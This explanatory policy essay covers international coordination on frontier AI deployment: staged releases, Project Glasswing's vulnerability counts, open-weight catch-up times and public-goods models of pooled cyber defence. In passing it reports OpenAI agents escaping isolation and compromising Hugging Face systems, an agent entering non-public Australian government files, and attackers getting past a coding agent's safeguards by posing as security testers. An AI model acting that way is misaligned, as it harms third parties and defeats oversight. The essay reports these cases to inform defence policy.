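# International coordination on frontier AI deployment: when joint investment in defence helps and when it collapses

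## What states would coordinate, and what counts as defence

International coordination on frontier AI deployment is the effort by governments to agree on when and to whom developers may release the most capable artificial intelligence models, and to share the work of defending against their misuse. Britain hosted a first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the first public institutes for testing advanced models opened at about the same time. Most of what governments have agreed since is voluntary.

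Software security is one area where states might want to agree. In 2026 a model built by the American developer Anthropic found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. The model then built an attack that would let a criminal forge security certificates and set up a fake bank website that looked just like the real one to customers. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report on its scheme to give selected defenders early use of the model, describes the case. wolfSSL's maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

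As far as Anthropic knows, most of the other flaws on its list are still unrepaired. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of suspected flaws its models find in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. On 2 November the tally stood at 37,966. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 6,009 to be real. The company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, some without outside review, and knew of 629 repairs, about one for every eight reports. Users must also install a repair before it protects them.

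These figures have critics. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, found only 217 entries marked as fixed in the ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside the tally, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, had analysed 34 of the 45 reports Anthropic sent him and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability. However, Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, pointed out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the work, because the ledger omits whatever Microsoft or Cisco quietly repair in their own products. Whichever count is more accurate, the model produces candidate vulnerabilities faster than people can check and repair them, and false alarms take up the time of the same few people.

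Anthropic is subject to American law, but wolfSSL is used almost everywhere. A hospital in a country with no AI industry can therefore be using software that contains the flaw, while that country's government has no say in who gets the model that finds it, or how soon.

### Frontier models and the ways to deploy them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, apply the term to systems such as Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and leave out the specialised AI techniques that security products have used for years. Which models qualify changes as the field advances. This makes agreements awkward to draft, because a model that was on the frontier last year no longer qualifies but still has the capabilities that made it dangerous.

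Deployment means putting a model to use, and it starts before any launch, when a developer's own staff run the model internally. OpenAI deployed models this way in July 2026 to test their hacking abilities, with some safeguards reduced. The models were working as agents, taking actions on computers by themselves. They got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Nobody had told them to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. An agreement limited to public launches would not have covered this case, and Woodward and Rogoyski criticise regulators for paying too much attention to the terms of release and too little to how models are run.

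The developer can also give vetted users access to a model. OpenAI provides cyber security models to NATO, the EU's cyber agency ENISA and the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland, as OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes. A public service is open to anyone with an account, but the model stays on machines that the developer or its hosts control, so they can watch for misuse and refuse requests.

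A developer loses that control when it releases an open-weight model. It publishes the model's weights (the numbers produced by training), so anyone with enough hardware can download and run the model without permission. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a recent example. In July 2026, the British and American government testing institutes tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models completed it in six or seven, though the testers had switched off the safeguards that apply to those models' ordinary customers.

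A developer can stop internal use, drop a vetted user or shut a public service, as Anthropic did worldwide in June 2026 after a US export directive required licences for foreign access to its two most advanced models. Nobody can recall open weights, and Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, took it as obvious that bad actors would strip out such a model's guardrails, retrain it on malicious data and ignore its licence. Even when a developer cuts off access, an attacker who has already used the model to find a flaw still knows about the flaw.

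### Defensive capacity

A country's defensive capacity is its ability to prevent, detect, withstand and recover from harm that AI makes possible. Most of this defence work happens outside the armed forces, and it differs a good deal between fields.

Defence can be quick in cyber security. Researchers at CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the software that runs MikroTik's routers. They tested each finding on real equipment and reported it to MikroTik, which released fixes. The Polish team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed.

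Biological preparedness is slower and more expensive than distributing software updates. Zelikow and colleagues give the example of vaccine design, which requires scientists to work with dangerous pathogens, and sometimes develop them, in costly high-containment laboratories. They thought the United States was poorly prepared for biological dangers even after COVID-19, and expected the risk to grow as AI models became linked to advances in biotechnology. Just as vaccine designers need to work with pathogens, Zelikow and colleagues expect that developing countermeasures against advanced AI will require advanced AI, which is why defenders ask for early access to frontier models.

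Responding to agents that act without authority is the newest of these fields, and Australia dealt with an early case in 2026. In June, an OpenAI agent on a research task entered a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. UA.News' *Sztuczna inteligencja staje się zagrożeniem dla bezpieczeństwa narodowego* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the Australian authorities only in September. The government's inquiry found that no confidential patient data had leaked. Its 18 recommendations, published on 10 November, included a duty to report dangerous behaviour by AI systems. This duty is a sensible first step because governments can't respond to intrusions they don't know about.

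### Who gains when one country pays

The Polish case also provides an example of a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it and is not used up by sharing. Any operator of an affected router can install MikroTik's repair without preventing others from doing the same.

Access to the model that helped find the flaws is a club good, meaning that members share it and whoever controls it can exclude outsiders. OpenAI chose to admit the Polish agency and could have refused. Each use of the model also takes computing power, which gives the club a reason to stay small that doesn't apply to sharing a software repair. NATO alone has used up to 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) in a month.

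A club of states can produce a public good, so a country outside the club still gets part of the protection. How much it gets depends on what software it runs. It receives security updates for widely used products, such as routers, along with everyone else. But analysts in member states are unlikely to examine a program that the country's tax office wrote for its own use. To protect that software, the country needs its own access to frontier AI or an ally that has access.

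Free riding means enjoying a shared good while leaving others to pay for it. A government that has never paid anyone to study router software can install the Polish repair the same afternoon. That may be good budgeting for that government, but if every government does the same, nobody studies the router. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies the point to preparedness for AI failures generally. The benefits spread over many parties, while the burden falls on the few who slow down, narrow a release or pay for standby capacity, so there is too little preparedness overall.

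How much this spending achieves depends on the offence–defence balance, which is what an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one full AI attempt on a simulated company network at about £65, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The best public models at the time completed more than half of the attack, but none finished it. In the July tests, closed models with their safeguards off got much further on another simulated network. Anthropic reports that defenders take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw.

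Comparing £65 with a fortnight doesn't show that the attacker has the advantage. The £65 buys an attempt, which may fail and which, in the Centre's tests, tended to be noisy enough for defenders to notice. The patch, once installed, closes that flaw to every attacker. The balance between attack and defence depends on how much money and time each side needs to succeed, and those figures are much harder to find.

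### What an agreement can do

States can agree on when frontier models are released. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed in 2026 that developers share each frontier model with a standards body up to 30 days before launch, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Sharing would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling in the United States. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders may hold an advantage. But if nobody repairs anything during the 30 days, the attack comes a month later and does the same damage.

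An agreement can also set rules for who gets access to a model, both during the delay and after it. At present the developer usually chooses, within any limits its home government sets. An agreement could instead require, for example, that every signatory's cyber agency receive a model on the same day.

States can also pool money, skill and information. Information is the easiest to share. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that AI models could outpace current cyber security practice within months, as The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) reported. ENISA pools money and skill as well, since the EU's common budget pays for its experts. With CERT-EU, the emergency team for the Union's own institutions, it used frontier models to review 27 software projects. Software maintainers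 assessed 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95 per cent, a far higher rate than Stenberg's. OpenAI credits the combination of AI and human expertise.

A government may want one of these functions and refuse another. For example, a state whose companies publish open weights could be willing to exchange warnings about new attacks but reject any waiting period.

### Whom an agreement binds

A treaty binds states under international law, even after their governments change. The International Health Regulations are the nearest working model. As Mengesha describes, they require states to report certain health threats within a fixed time, so that others learn of an outbreak while its seriousness is still uncertain. No treaty requires similar reporting for the release of frontier models. Such a treaty would bind developers only if their home states passed a law or attached conditions to a licence.

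Signatories to a political declaration risk little beyond their reputations. In November 2026 six states and ten companies backed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Under it, the companies accept some independent testing and promise early warnings and a means of shutting systems down. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the governments of the United States and China did not sign. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). In September more than twenty leaders had endorsed another non-binding text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

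A memorandum between agencies commits them to a way of working, but it does not oblige a parliament to fund them or a developer to hand over a model. The British and American institutes signed one, and by the end of 2024 they were testing unreleased models from leading companies together. This is modest, but it puts engineers from two governments to work on the same model, which no declaration has done by itself. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* is looser still, and records an intention that the two countries' institutes should collaborate.

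A company's own commitment binds only that company, and only for as long as it keeps its policy. At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised not to release models whose risks exceeded a threshold that each company set for itself as intolerable. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals allow it to lower its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This is understandable for a competitor, but it means another country's defence ministry could not plan around the promise.

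### The actors

Woodward and Rogoyski use the term "producer states" for the states that host frontier developers, in practice the United States and China. These two control about nine-tenths of the computing power used to build and run frontier systems. All other states are "dependent states", which rely to varying degrees on models made under another state's jurisdiction. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that the middle powers among them fared better in earlier cyber crises when they worked together. Some middle powers, like Poland, still have skills that protect people well beyond their borders.

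Safety institutes are government bodies that test AI models and advise on what they find. Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan each have one, though not all use that name. Among international bodies, the United Nations brings governments together and has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose first thematic brief appeared in September 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). NATO uses AI models to protect its own networks.

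That leaves the developers, who know most about the models and make the first decision about each release. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported in December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked on the same day for strict limits. Their leaders have not agreed on who should impose them. Hassabis wants an industry-funded body backed by Washington, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Either body would be American, so the hospital running wolfSSL in another country would depend on a decision in which its government had no vote.

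## How a staged release gives defenders time

The hospital running wolfSSL is safe from the flaw only after somebody has found it, written a patch and installed the patch on the hospital's machines. A staged release is meant to leave time for this work. The developer deploys its model in steps, giving defenders or other vetted users access before the public. Their head start lasts until attackers get an equivalent capability.

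### From discovery to installed repair

In a staged release, a developer first gives its model to people who maintain or protect software. They run it over their code and get a list of suspected flaws. Somebody has to reproduce each one, since some are false alarms, and report the real ones to the program's maintainer. The maintainer writes a fix, tests it and releases a new version, which every user then has to install. Meanwhile, other developers are training their own models, and eventually one of them releases a model that anyone can use to find the same flaws.

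A short formula relates these steps:

exposure = max(0, time to find + time to repair + time to install − head start)

Exposure here is the time when attackers have an equivalent model and the flaw is still unpatched on users' machines. Defenders who finish patching before attackers have such a model have no exposure, so the formula has a minimum of zero.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that defenders need one month to find a flaw, maintainers need two to repair it and users need six to install the repair, for a total of nine months. If a staged release gives defenders a five-month head start, users are exposed for four months. Installing the repair in three months instead of six would cut the exposure to one month, as would extending the head start to eight months. A model that found the flaw instantly would shorten the exposure by only one month, because finding it takes only one of the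 nine months.

Real software is messier, mostly in ways that make things worse for defenders. Users install repairs at different times, so a single figure for installation hides the slow organisations. Publishing a repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Anthropic therefore waits 45 days after a repair appears before releasing full technical details, and will wait 30 days under a policy that starts in January 2027. Users who are slow to install the repair can be exposed during that wait, even if the head start hasn't ended. Attackers may also have already found a flaw without AI.

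### Why a head start exists and why it ends

The richest AI developers tend to be the first to reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones, because they spend the most. In 2023, Pilz, Heim and Brown explained in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why these developers keep their lead even though others copy them quickly. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, more developers can afford to reach any given level of performance, but the richest can use the same savings to train something better still.

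*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) urges governments to work on adaptation, meaning measures that reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread, as well as on existing strategies. Those strategies often try to influence which AI systems developers build and how those systems spread. This gets harder as the number of developers grows, and it obstructs good uses along with bad ones.

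In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner calls the period before dangerous AI capabilities spread an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare. She accepts that the danger is real, but argues against trying to keep dangerous models away from bad actors indefinitely, because the cost of matching a fixed level of capability falls quickly. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about anyone who owned a large enough plot of soil.

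Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new models private for some months or years, as in a staged release. Researchers can also forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, for example by running trials of how much a model helps people make biological weapons. Her buffer can therefore start before any defender has access to the model, so it can be longer than the head start in the formula. It also gives time for defences that don't use AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment or teaching the operators of power and water systems what to expect.

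A staged release does not guarantee defenders enough time. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the defenders' head start without any new release.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a staged release on a large scale in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the wolfSSL flaw, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic said that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that such capabilities would soon reach people with no commitment to using them safely.

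About 50 organisations got access first, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, from over 15 countries. The new group included operators of power, water and health systems, and suppliers whose code many other organisations use. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on that partner could affect more than 100 million people.

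OpenAI has also staged access, limiting the release of GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions as it did with the models it supplies to NATO and European agencies. Anthropic has published far more about results, so most of the public evidence on how staged release works in practice comes from Glasswing.

The largest figures come from Anthropic itself, which said in May that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. By October, the partners' total for April to July had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic had found another 5,500 by scanning open-source code itself. More than 33,000 of the combined total counted as serious. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher.

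Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reported that only 33 organisations supplied the October data, and that they and Anthropic had released a little over 9,300 patches. That is roughly one patch for every 14 flaws. The share repaired may be higher because one patch can close several flaws, but outsiders can't check either figure.

Repairs to open-source software are easier to track over time. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of 97 repairs. By 2 November the figures were 5,087 and 629. Maintainers were therefore releasing about 100 repairs a month, and at that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the reports already sent. This projection is crude, because some repairs go uncounted, some reports are wrong, and the pace may improve. Still, it suggests that Anthropic's two-week average for patching a serious flaw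 is a poor guide to the "time to repair" in the formula, because that average leaves out flaws that have not yet been patched.

Some maintainers have understandably asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, but defenders lose as much of their head start while a flaw waits to be reported as they do while a report waits in a maintainer's inbox.

### What outsiders have been able to check

Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher, has followed the public records since the project began. His company sells data on vulnerabilities, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can repeat most of his counts. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in early September Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs, while the ledger published beside it listed 202. Two months later the dashboard figure had risen by 208 and the ledger figure by 15.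 Maintainers sometimes ship a repair without a public notice, which may explain part of the gap. Garrity suspects nobody has reviewed the ledger properly.

He also compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 per cent those ratings. If the maintainers are right, much of the queue can wait, and the exposure that matters is smaller than it appears from the headline totals.

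VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 flaws with public identifiers that it could trace to Anthropic, two of which attackers had exploited. Garrity takes this as evidence against the project's warnings of danger. But a successful head start would also keep the number of exploited flaws low, because defenders would repair flaws before anyone attacked them, so the figure can't show which explanation is right.

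In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier rejected the claim that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, and complained that Anthropic withheld the details needed to judge its results. If he is right about the model, attackers with access to rival models already had much of its capability in April, so the staged release gave defenders almost no head start.

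There is some evidence against him. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks. But Mozilla compared two Anthropic models, and AISI tested attacks on a network, which is a different skill from finding flaws in source code. It seems likely that Mythos Preview was ahead of its rivals in April, but we can't tell from these results by how many months.

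The public records also suggest how quickly a head start shrinks. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670. Garrity's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else will find and fix the flaw first.

From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45 days (Help Net Security, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, 2026). Anthropic's reason is that a bug found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. It will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet protocols.

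A shorter deadline puts pressure on maintainers without increasing their capacity to fix flaws. Anthropic helps by including a suggested patch in its reports where it can. If a maintainer still misses the deadline, publication reveals the flaw to attackers, who no longer need a capable model to find it.

### How long other developers take to catch up

The head start ends when attackers can use an equivalent model without supervision, so the lag between closed and open-weight models roughly measures its length. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were about 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) later put the general lag at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

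In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open models with closed models that had performed about as well on its cyber security tests. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The open models are also much cheaper to run, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* noted, so an attacker can afford more attempts.

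The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, published later that month, examines one open model in more detail. In the first of two kinds of test, the model had to turn 41 recently discovered vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open model. However, it never reached the most severe outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target machine. The best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

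In the second test, on the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt in ten. A human expert would need about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network was weakly defended, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on the V8 test alone, so the comparison with closed models is imprecise.

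The two institutes published the assessment on 23 July, and Moonshot had promised to release the full weights by 27 July. Defenders who read the assessment had about four days' notice, which is enough time to warn people but far too little to make repairs.

If AISI's lag of four to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, an open model of similar skill would have appeared between August and November 2026. Anthropic was more optimistic, predicting in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Kimi K3's failure to take full control in any of the V8 tests suggests that the most advanced skills take longer to match than average scores do. Defenders should probably still plan around the shorter estimates, because the gap has been narrowing and early repairs do no harm.

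### Why one country's delay runs out

An agreement can set how long developers wait before a public release, but it can't set how fast everyone else catches up. The head start is whichever of the two is shorter:

head start = min(agreed delay, catch-up time of developers outside the agreement)

In the invented example, defenders need nine months to finish their work. Suppose the United States makes its developers wait twelve months, but a Chinese developer matches the model after five months and publishes the weights. Defenders still get a five-month head start and are then exposed for four months, as before. The other seven months of American delay do not lengthen the head start.

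If China joins and applies the same twelve-month rule, and the fastest developer outside both countries needs eight months, the head start grows to eight months and the exposure falls to one month. If users also installed repairs in three months instead of six, the work would take six months in all and defenders would finish with two months to spare.

The time a second producer state adds therefore depends on which developer comes third and how far behind it is. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 all come from Chinese developers, so China's participation would probably make the largest difference at present. It would have to include open-weight releases, because a Chinese rule that covered only public services would leave the head start at five months. The third developer might also catch up faster than expected, because it could build on open models released before the agreement began.

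Even an agreement between both producer states would weaken with time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models actors who compare what a capability is worth to them with what it costs to acquire. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, and the number who want it increasingly exceeds the number the rules allow to have it. The delay therefore has to be short enough for the agreement to last through it. This is a good reason to agree on months of preparation for each new capability rather than a permanent ban, which somebody will eventually find easy to break.

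The head start can also end if the developer opens its service to the public and attackers get around the safeguards. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state got around the safeguards on the company's coding agent by persuading it that it was doing defensive security tests, and used it against about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A public launch is safe for defenders only to the extent that the safeguards can distinguish attackers from security testers.

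### The defenders who have to wait

The most serious objection to staged release is that it also delays defenders' access to the tool. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities, when it had about 200 partners. A small software company that isn't a partner has the same flaws as one that is, and it may later face the same attackers without any preparation. States that rely on a foreign developer have a further worry, because the developer's home government can cut off even vetted users, as the June export directive showed.

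Evidence suggests that wider access would lead to more repairs. In three weeks, business customers used one of Anthropic's generally available models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, more than three times the number of open-source repairs Anthropic knew of by November. Anthropic attributes the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually wait for volunteers. A staged release may therefore delay access for the people who could shorten the repair stage.

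Safeguards can also hinder defenders. *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Users with the basic level of defensive access got through four. At the next level, which lets testers simulate attacks on systems they have permission to test, the safeguards blocked nothing and the model completed 34 attempts.

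The company ran these tests itself, and they measured attack operations, most of which basic access is partly meant to block. But defenders often have to attack a flaw to find out whether it is dangerous. Individual researchers can't get the access level that allows this, and organisations may wait weeks for approval. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the least restricted level, which covers power grids and interbank transfers.

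Admitting more defenders to the early release would address this better than releasing the tool to everyone immediately. Immediate release gives attackers the tool before any repairs exist, and in the invented example it would lengthen the exposure from four months to nine. Adding defenders creates much less risk, as long as the developer can check who they are. Early access should go first to organisations that can repair their own code and send the repairs to many users, because finding more flaws for overworked volunteers mainly adds to their backlog of repairs.

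Organisations that will never get early access can also use the head start. Anthropic recommends measures such as multi-factor authentication, safer default settings and thorough logs, which protect a network even when a patch is late. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A hospital can change its default passwords without a frontier model, but someone has to warn it that it has little time to do so.

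The objection becomes much stronger once open models have caught up. If an equivalent open model is available after five months, attackers can use it from then on, and continuing a twelve-month delay mostly withholds the better tool from defenders. An agreement on staged release therefore needs a rule for ending the delay early, and someone to monitor open models closely enough to know when to apply it.

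## How pooled work protects more than one country

One country can monitor open models on behalf of many. Once the British and American institutes had published their assessment of Kimi K3, any government could use the results without repeating the tests. But somebody has to change the default passwords in each hospital, and careful work in one country doesn't protect hospitals in another. How much countries gain by pooling their work depends on how separate efforts combine, which varies by task.

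### Three rules for combining efforts

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what everyone contributed. The economist Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules that matter in practice. The amount of a best-shot good equals the largest single contribution, and the amount of a weakest-link good equals the smallest. For three countries that contribute x, y and z:

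sum: protection = x + y + z

best shot: protection = max(x, y, z)

weakest link: protection = min(x, y, z)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the countries contribute 10, 4 and 1 units of effort. They get 15 units of protection under the sum rule, 10 under best shot and 1 under weakest link. Their alliance then raises money for five more units of effort.

| Where the five new units go | Contributions afterwards | Sum | Best shot | Weakest link |
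|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet spent | 10, 4, 1 | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| All to the strongest country | 15, 4, 1 | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| All to the middle country | 10, 9, 1 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| All to the weakest country | 10, 4, 6 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Four to the weakest, one to the middle | 10, 5, 5 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

Under the sum rule, it doesn't matter who gets the money. Under best shot, the money helps only if it goes to the strongest country, because all five units would raise the middle country only to 9, still less than the strongest country already has. Under weakest link, giving everything to the weakest country wastes some of the money, because protection is then limited by the middle country's level of 4. Raising both the weakest and middle countries to 5 works better. Equal shares for all three are probably the easiest to negotiate, but they do rather badly under both of Hirshleifer's rules,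 giving about 11.7 under best shot and 2.7 under weakest link.

The rule also affects how willing countries are to pay. Hirshleifer calculated that free riding does less damage under weakest link than under the sum rule, and more under best shot. A country that neglects a weakest-link good lowers its own protection, but with a best-shot good it can hope that another country will pay. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) observed the same pattern in experiments with volunteers, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

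In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett asks how to design institutions that give governments a reason to supply global public goods. His earlier chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) gives examples of each rule. Cuts in greenhouse gases add up wherever they happen. The polio vaccines are a best-shot good because one private American organisation, the March of Dimes, paid for the research behind both, and the whole world uses them. Antibiotic resistance depends on the weakest link, because resistant bacteria that develop in one careless country can spread to all the others.

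Many tasks fall between these rules. *Cross-Cutting Issues* treats the rules as separate types, but *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) also models "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still help, and "better-shot" goods, where the largest matters most but smaller ones also help. Most defensive work in this field seems to fit one of these two intermediate types.

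### Finding flaws in shared software

Once one team has reported a flaw in widely used software and the maintainer has released a fix, a second team that finds the same flaw adds nothing. In January 2026 the maintainers of OpenSSL, an encryption library used across the internet, announced twelve previously unknown flaws. According to AISLE, whose account appears in Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), its AI system found all twelve. AISLE also takes credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws given a public identifier for 2025. If this is right, one contributor provided nearly all the protection that OpenSSL's users gained from such discoveries.

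The best-documented test of this kind of work is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the final, which seven of the original 42 teams reached. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, including some that hospitals use. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on past ones, so that the AI models could not have seen the answers in training.

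Each team entered an automated system, which ran for about 143 hours without human help. To prove a flaw existed, a system had to produce an input that triggered it, for example by crashing the program. It could then submit a patch, which had to remove the flaw without breaking anything else. Systems also earned points for judging whether warnings from other security tools were correct, and for matching each flaw to its patch. Patches earned about three times as many points as proofs, and later submissions earned fewer points, with a maximum reduction of half.

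The finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. The finalists also found 18 real flaws and wrote patches for 11 of them. Submitting a patch took 45 minutes on average.

The seven teams together spent $359,000 on computing during the final, including $82,000 on language models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. This running cost comes to about $152 per successful task. It excludes the two years that teams spent building their systems and the $8.5 million in prizes for the top three. DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become open source, so another country can now pay only the running cost of using systems whose development American taxpayers have already funded.

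Barrett's condition is that a country will pay for such a tool alone if it gains more than the tool costs. Suppose the tool is worth 10 to one country, 4 to another and 1 to a third. If it costs 8 to build, the first country comes out ahead even if it pays the whole bill. Barrett puts polio vaccines in this category, with the United States as the country that gained enough. If the tool costs 12, no country will build it alone, although the three together would gain 3. They then have to share the bill, as European governments did for the physics laboratory CERN.

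Pooling can also improve the best single effort. The challenge's winner, Team Atlanta, brought together the American university Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. In the invented example, three national teams working separately provide 10 units of protection. One joint team could provide up to 15 if its members' efforts added up fully.

The detailed scores show the limits of describing this work as a best-shot good. Team Atlanta finished first with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for second-placed Trail of Bits. But third-placed Theori did better than Team Atlanta at proving flaws in Java programs, and Team Atlanta's system failed on every challenge from one Java project. Only one team has to find a given flaw, but no team was best at finding all of them, so a second team adds whatever the first one missed. For a long list of flaws, the work is therefore a better-shot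 good and partly a sum.

Zhang and colleagues also found that much of the winner's lead came after the systems of its closest rivals, Trail of Bits and Theori, stopped working partway through the final. The winner, Team Atlanta, said its greatest challenge was balancing innovation and stability. Several of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, but institutional loyalty is unlikely to have produced their explanation, because it makes the victory look less like the result of superior AI.

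Under laboratory conditions, they then ran an ordinary fuzzer, which feeds software varied inputs until something breaks. It could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws without any AI. They estimate that a system that reliably applied such basic techniques would have finished in the top three. An alliance that relies on one brilliant team is therefore taking an unnecessary risk, and a country with modest skills can run a useful backup.

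Google's Big Sleep is an example of a single company supplying the best shot. Google DeepMind built this AI agent with Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown software flaws. By November 2024 the agent had made its first real discovery, a flaw in SQLite, which ITPro describes as the most widely deployed open-source database engine. In 2025 it found another SQLite flaw, which Google said hackers were preparing to use, according to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. If that is correct, Google's work protected SQLite users in every country, including those whose governments didn't know about the tool.

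### Warnings about attacks

Google explains in *A summer of security* that its threat intelligence staff, who track what attackers are doing, supplied information that led Big Sleep to that second flaw. Even the best tool for finding flaws may look in the wrong place without information from others.

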